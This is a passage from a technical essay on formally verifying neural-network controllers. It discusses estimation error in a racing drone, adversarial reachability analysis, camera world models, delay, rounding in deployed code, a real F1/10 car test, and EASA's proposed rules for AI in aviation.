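A real drone has to estimate its state from its sensors. If its estimate of the true state $x$ is wrong by $e$, the policy outputs $\pi(x+e)$ instead of $\pi(x)$, so a proof that assumes the exact state applies to a different closed loop from the real drone's.

For the level drone with vertical acceleration $-4p-4v$, estimation errors of 0.1 m in height and 0.1 m/s in velocity can change the command by 0.8 m/s² and hold the drone 0.2 m from its target. A racing policy can react much more sharply. Nothing prevents MonoRace's network from moving a motor command from zero to full within one 2 ms step. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that the network is designed to receive a perfect state estimate.

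The estimate comes from a Kalman filter, which combines accelerometer and gyroscope readings with positions calculated from gate corners in camera images. The accelerometer can measure up to 16 times gravity, but hard turns and vibration pushed it past this limit. Its output then became erratic instead of staying at the maximum, and the filter's estimate quickly diverged. This happened mostly in the split-S, where the drone flies through an upper gate and dives back through the one below.

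The team responded by replacing the measured acceleration with the model's prediction whenever the two differed by more than 22 m/s². This does not catch smaller faults. An error just below the threshold that lasts 0.1 seconds puts the velocity estimate off by about 2.2 m/s and the position estimate off by about 0.11 m. While the replacement is active, the estimate also depends on the drone model, so an error in the model affects both $d$ and $e$.

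The camera's long cables bent under high thrust and sometimes touched other electronics, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images in ten recorded flights. The filter discards measurements that disagree too much with its prediction, and the drone completed two laps with half its images corrupted. Two other flights crashed. In one, the camera failed completely. In the other, 75% of the images were corrupted, and the drone flew more than 25 m without a valid image, passed through one gate and hit the next.

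Even without interference, the position estimate drifts between usable images. On the fastest successful flight, only 963 of 1,620 images showed enough gate corners to calculate a position. When a position is calculated from four corners of a gate 5 m away, the filter's noise formula gives it a standard deviation of about 18 cm.

A worst-case proof needs a bound on the estimation error, which a standard deviation does not provide. A single bound for the whole flight would have to cover the hardest manoeuvres, where both sensors are least reliable. After a complete camera failure, the error can keep growing, so no fixed bound holds. Yang and colleagues included estimation error when they verified a lidar-equipped planar quadrotor, but their simulated sensor has no noise.

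### Letting an adversary choose the error

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability normally looks for the best possible control and assumes that the controller knows the true state. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, instead fix the policy and let an adversary choose the estimation error and the disturbance. The value function then depends on

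$$\min_{|e|\le\bar e,\ d}\ \nabla V\cdot f\big(x,\pi(x+e),d\big),$$

where $\bar e$ is the largest permitted error in each state variable. This minimum is hard to compute when $\pi$ is a network. The verifier α,β-CROWN therefore bounds the commands that the network can issue over the box of possible estimates, and the method minimizes over those commands. The result is sound but can be pessimistic.

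One test system is an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s, with three state variables. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from images from a camera on the wing. The aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds. Each calculation used a grid of about a million points and took at most two seconds.

Lin and colleagues derived $\bar e$ from the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator. The controller is safe from its starting state if the bounds contain 99.68% of those errors, but not if they contain 99.7%, although controllers with other gains are safe at 99.7%.

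This percentage refers to individual errors, not whole runs. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 200 in a 20-second run. If the errors were independent, nearly half of all such runs would contain at least one error outside the bounds. That error wouldn't necessarily cause an accident, but the proof wouldn't cover the run. For 99% of runs to have no errors outside the bounds, the bounds would have to contain about 99.995% of individual errors.

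The other system is a rover that drives at 1 m/s among obstacles in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 m per second along each axis until it switches on its headlights. Bounding the network took about 30 minutes, and computing the value function took 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues used these results to derive a rule for when the rover must switch on its headlights.

They also tested random simulation on this rover, using a predictive controller instead of the network. They simulated 10,000 runs from each state on the grid, with random estimation errors. These runs missed many states from which a collision was possible. Random errors often cancel out, whereas the adversary can keep pushing the estimate in the most harmful direction.

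In a separate comparison, NNV, a tool that propagates sets, computed unsafe regions with 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of those from the new method. But both of Lin and colleagues' systems have only three state variables, few enough to cover the state space with a grid.

### Replacing the camera with a network

An error bound such as $\bar e$ does not show how the errors arise. The alternative is to include the images in the proof. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the camera with a small network $g(x,z)$ that generates the image the camera would capture from state $x$. The numbers $z$ describe conditions such as lighting, each within a fixed range. A verifier can then bound the whole chain from state to image, estimate, command and next state for all values of $z$ in those ranges.

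Akinwande and colleagues tested their verification method on a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. The car has two state variables, distance and speed, and its camera images measure 32 by 32 pixels. The controller acts 20 times a second for about 12 seconds. They divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and tried to prove or refute safety for each. The earlier method in the table replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an established type of image generator.

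| Images | Method | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, from a GAN | Earlier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, from the same GAN | New | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, from the new image network | New | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the unsafe cells would be unsafe with any controller. Even at the model's maximum deceleration of 7.9 m/s², the car could not stop in time from about 32% of the starting states.

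The new image network for colour has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.9 million for the GAN it replaces, and reproduces unseen images more accurately. Almost all the undecided colour cells are ones the program had not yet analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing them would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

To make the colour proof feasible, the researchers also replaced the benchmark's perception network with a simpler one. Within ten GPU-hours, the program verified 120 cells with the simpler network and ten with the original, but the original estimates distance more than twice as accurately.

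A drone would require far more computation because its view depends on six variables, three for position and three for attitude. Dividing each into 100 parts gives a trillion cells, even before adding velocity. At the average time per cell for the grey images, these cells would take about 12 million years on one graphics processor. MonoRace's perception network also receives 144 times as many pixels.

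The proofs apply to the image network, which has no formal link to a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested the network on simulated images. If $z$ describes only light and weather, the proofs do not cover camera faults such as a loose cable that fills the image with coloured bars.

### Delay and sampling

By the time a delayed command takes effect, the drone has left the state the command was computed for. Because the level drone corrects its height slowly, it stays stable with delays of up to 0.32 seconds. If its policy corrected errors ten times as fast, with acceleration $-400p-40v$, the limit would be 0.032 seconds. MonoRace's images are 0.017 seconds old when they arrive, which is more than half of that limit.

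A proof can include a delay by adding the commands issued during the delay to the state. A 17 ms delay spans nine of MonoRace's control steps, so with four motor commands per step, this adds 36 variables to the 17 that describe the drone. MonoRace instead uses its motion sensors to bring the old estimate up to date, and a proof could include the remaining error in $e$. But the 0.103 m error that remained in simulation is a root-mean-square value, so the largest error was greater.

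The simulator's time step matters too. MonoRace's simulator advances in steps of 10 ms, while the onboard policy acts every 2 ms. In one simulated step, a motor makes 40% of a commanded change, whereas a real motor with the same 25 ms time constant makes only 33% in the same time. A proof about the simulator's equations would therefore describe a drone whose motors respond faster than the real one's.

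### From exact arithmetic to running code

Some safety proofs fail if the command has any error, however small. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, illustrate this with a robot at a distance $p$ from a wall. Every $T$ seconds it chooses a speed $v\ge0$ towards the wall, with $Tv\le p$. In exact arithmetic it never hits the wall. But once it reaches the wall, the only safe speed is zero, and any positive error causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the robot cannot reverse and errors may move it forwards a little at every step.

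If the robot can reverse, it can choose a speed that satisfies

$$p-T(v+\delta)\ge0,$$

which keeps it safe for any speed error of up to $\delta$.

The safe envelope for the descending planar quadrotor has the same weakness. At its edge, only full thrust is allowed, so the drone leaves the envelope if a motor delivers only 99% of the commanded thrust. Calculating the stopping distance with a deceleration of 15.3 m/s² instead of 17 m/s² allows for a 10% shortfall in braking. The calculated stopping distance at 3.2 m/s then increases from 0.30 m to 0.33 m.

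Teuber and colleagues check for this weakness by modeling control as a game. An opponent may alter the sensor reading within fixed limits. The controller then chooses a command from the envelope, which the opponent may also alter within fixed limits. The envelope is robust if the controller can always choose a command that remains safe despite these changes.

The next step is to prove that the network's command stays inside a robust envelope even after any permitted error. Finally, the program Daisy translates the network into fixed-point code and guarantees that rounding changes the output by at most $\delta$. This extends VerSAILLE's proof from an idealized network to the code that runs on the chip, and the guarantee still has no time limit.

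Their main example is a car that follows another car. They had to revise the envelope from the earlier VerSAILLE work, which was not robust because it relied on exactly full braking. The network has 256 neurons and more than 12,000 parameters, slightly more than MonoRace's. Verifying it with acceleration errors of up to 1.0 took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2.0 minutes without errors. Generating the code took about an hour and a half.

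The code needs 567 clock cycles per command, which is less than 6 microseconds on a 100 MHz chip, so a policy of this size can be computed on time. But the guaranteed bound on its rounding error uses up the entire error allowance of 1.0, leaving none for imprecise brakes. More precise arithmetic would free part of that allowance for them.

Teuber and colleagues also produced code for two networks that advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft. These networks choose from a short list of instructions, so a tiny rounding error can change the choice when two instructions score almost equally. The proof must show that every instruction the network could choose in such a near-tie is safe.

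### A verified car in a real hallway

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) tested verified networks on a real F1/10 car, a small autonomous racing car. The networks steered using only lidar as the car drove at up to 2.4 m/s through a hallway with right-angled turns.

They trained 12 networks in simulation, six with each of two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3. The verifier had to prove that the car stays more than 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds, from any starting position in a 20 cm wide strip. It succeeded for 10 of the 12. Each network received 21 lidar beams, although the real sensor has 1,081. With 61 beams, none of the proofs finished.

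Each network then drove the real car ten times with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall.

| Training | Neurons per layer | Networks proved safe | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG | 128 | 2 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
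| TD3 | 64 | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3 | 128 | 3 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

With the surfaces covered, 91% of runs were safe. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the environment resembles the model. Their counts don't establish this, because the two unverified networks did at least as well, with 19 of 20 runs safe compared with 90 of 100 for the ten verified networks. The results do show that the model was fairly accurate under these conditions, although the verified networks still crashed in one run out of ten.

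The crashes came from lidar faults. When a beam bounces off a shiny surface, the sensor registers no obstacle in that direction. Covering the surfaces reduced these faults but didn't eliminate them. With the surfaces uncovered, the ten verified networks were safe in only 64 of 100 runs, and one network crashed in all of its runs. The proofs were still correct for the model, in which every beam returns the true distance.

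The networks that were easier to verify also tended to perform better with missing beams. Those for which the verifier could use starting intervals of 0.5 cm were safe in 74% of runs with the surfaces uncovered, compared with 40% for those that required intervals of 0.2 cm. But the training algorithm could explain the difference, because all the networks trained with TD3 are in the easier group. The only DDPG network in that group was safe in two of ten runs.

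Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five beams near the turn, but none of the training algorithms they used produced a network that tolerated the missing beams.

Yang et al., Li et al., and Harapanahalli et al. tested their verified quadrotor controllers in simulation, so their results do not allow the same comparison for drones.

### What European aviation rules ask for

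The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules for machine learning in aviation. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI that learns from data, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026.

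In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out the evidence it expects from developers. They must declare the conditions in which the system will operate and show that it works safely and reliably in those conditions. The evidence includes robustness tests, checks that the training data are representative, and monitoring after the system enters service. The amount required depends on the safety risk and on how much people rely on the system.

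The paper also suggests questions for regulators to ask developers. One is how they have verified that the model generalizes and is robust. Claims about generalization, which means performing well on data not seen in training, are usually statistical. Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback* (2021) quotes an earlier EASA paper that calls guaranteeing generalization the main challenge. A network verifier can prove robustness to small input changes. Another question is whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, which for a drone would include a saturated accelerometer or a failed camera.

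EASA's conference paper requires no formal proof and sets no failure rate or number of test flights. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but it does not recommend specific methods or tools. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that EASA sets objectives but that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools or methods for meeting them.

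Guidance for a policy like MonoRace's is at an earlier stage. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for the new rules, bases them on 2024 guidance for systems that assist people or act under human oversight. The guidance first covered reinforcement learning and operations without a human present in a draft that EASA (2026) opened for comment until August 12, 2026.
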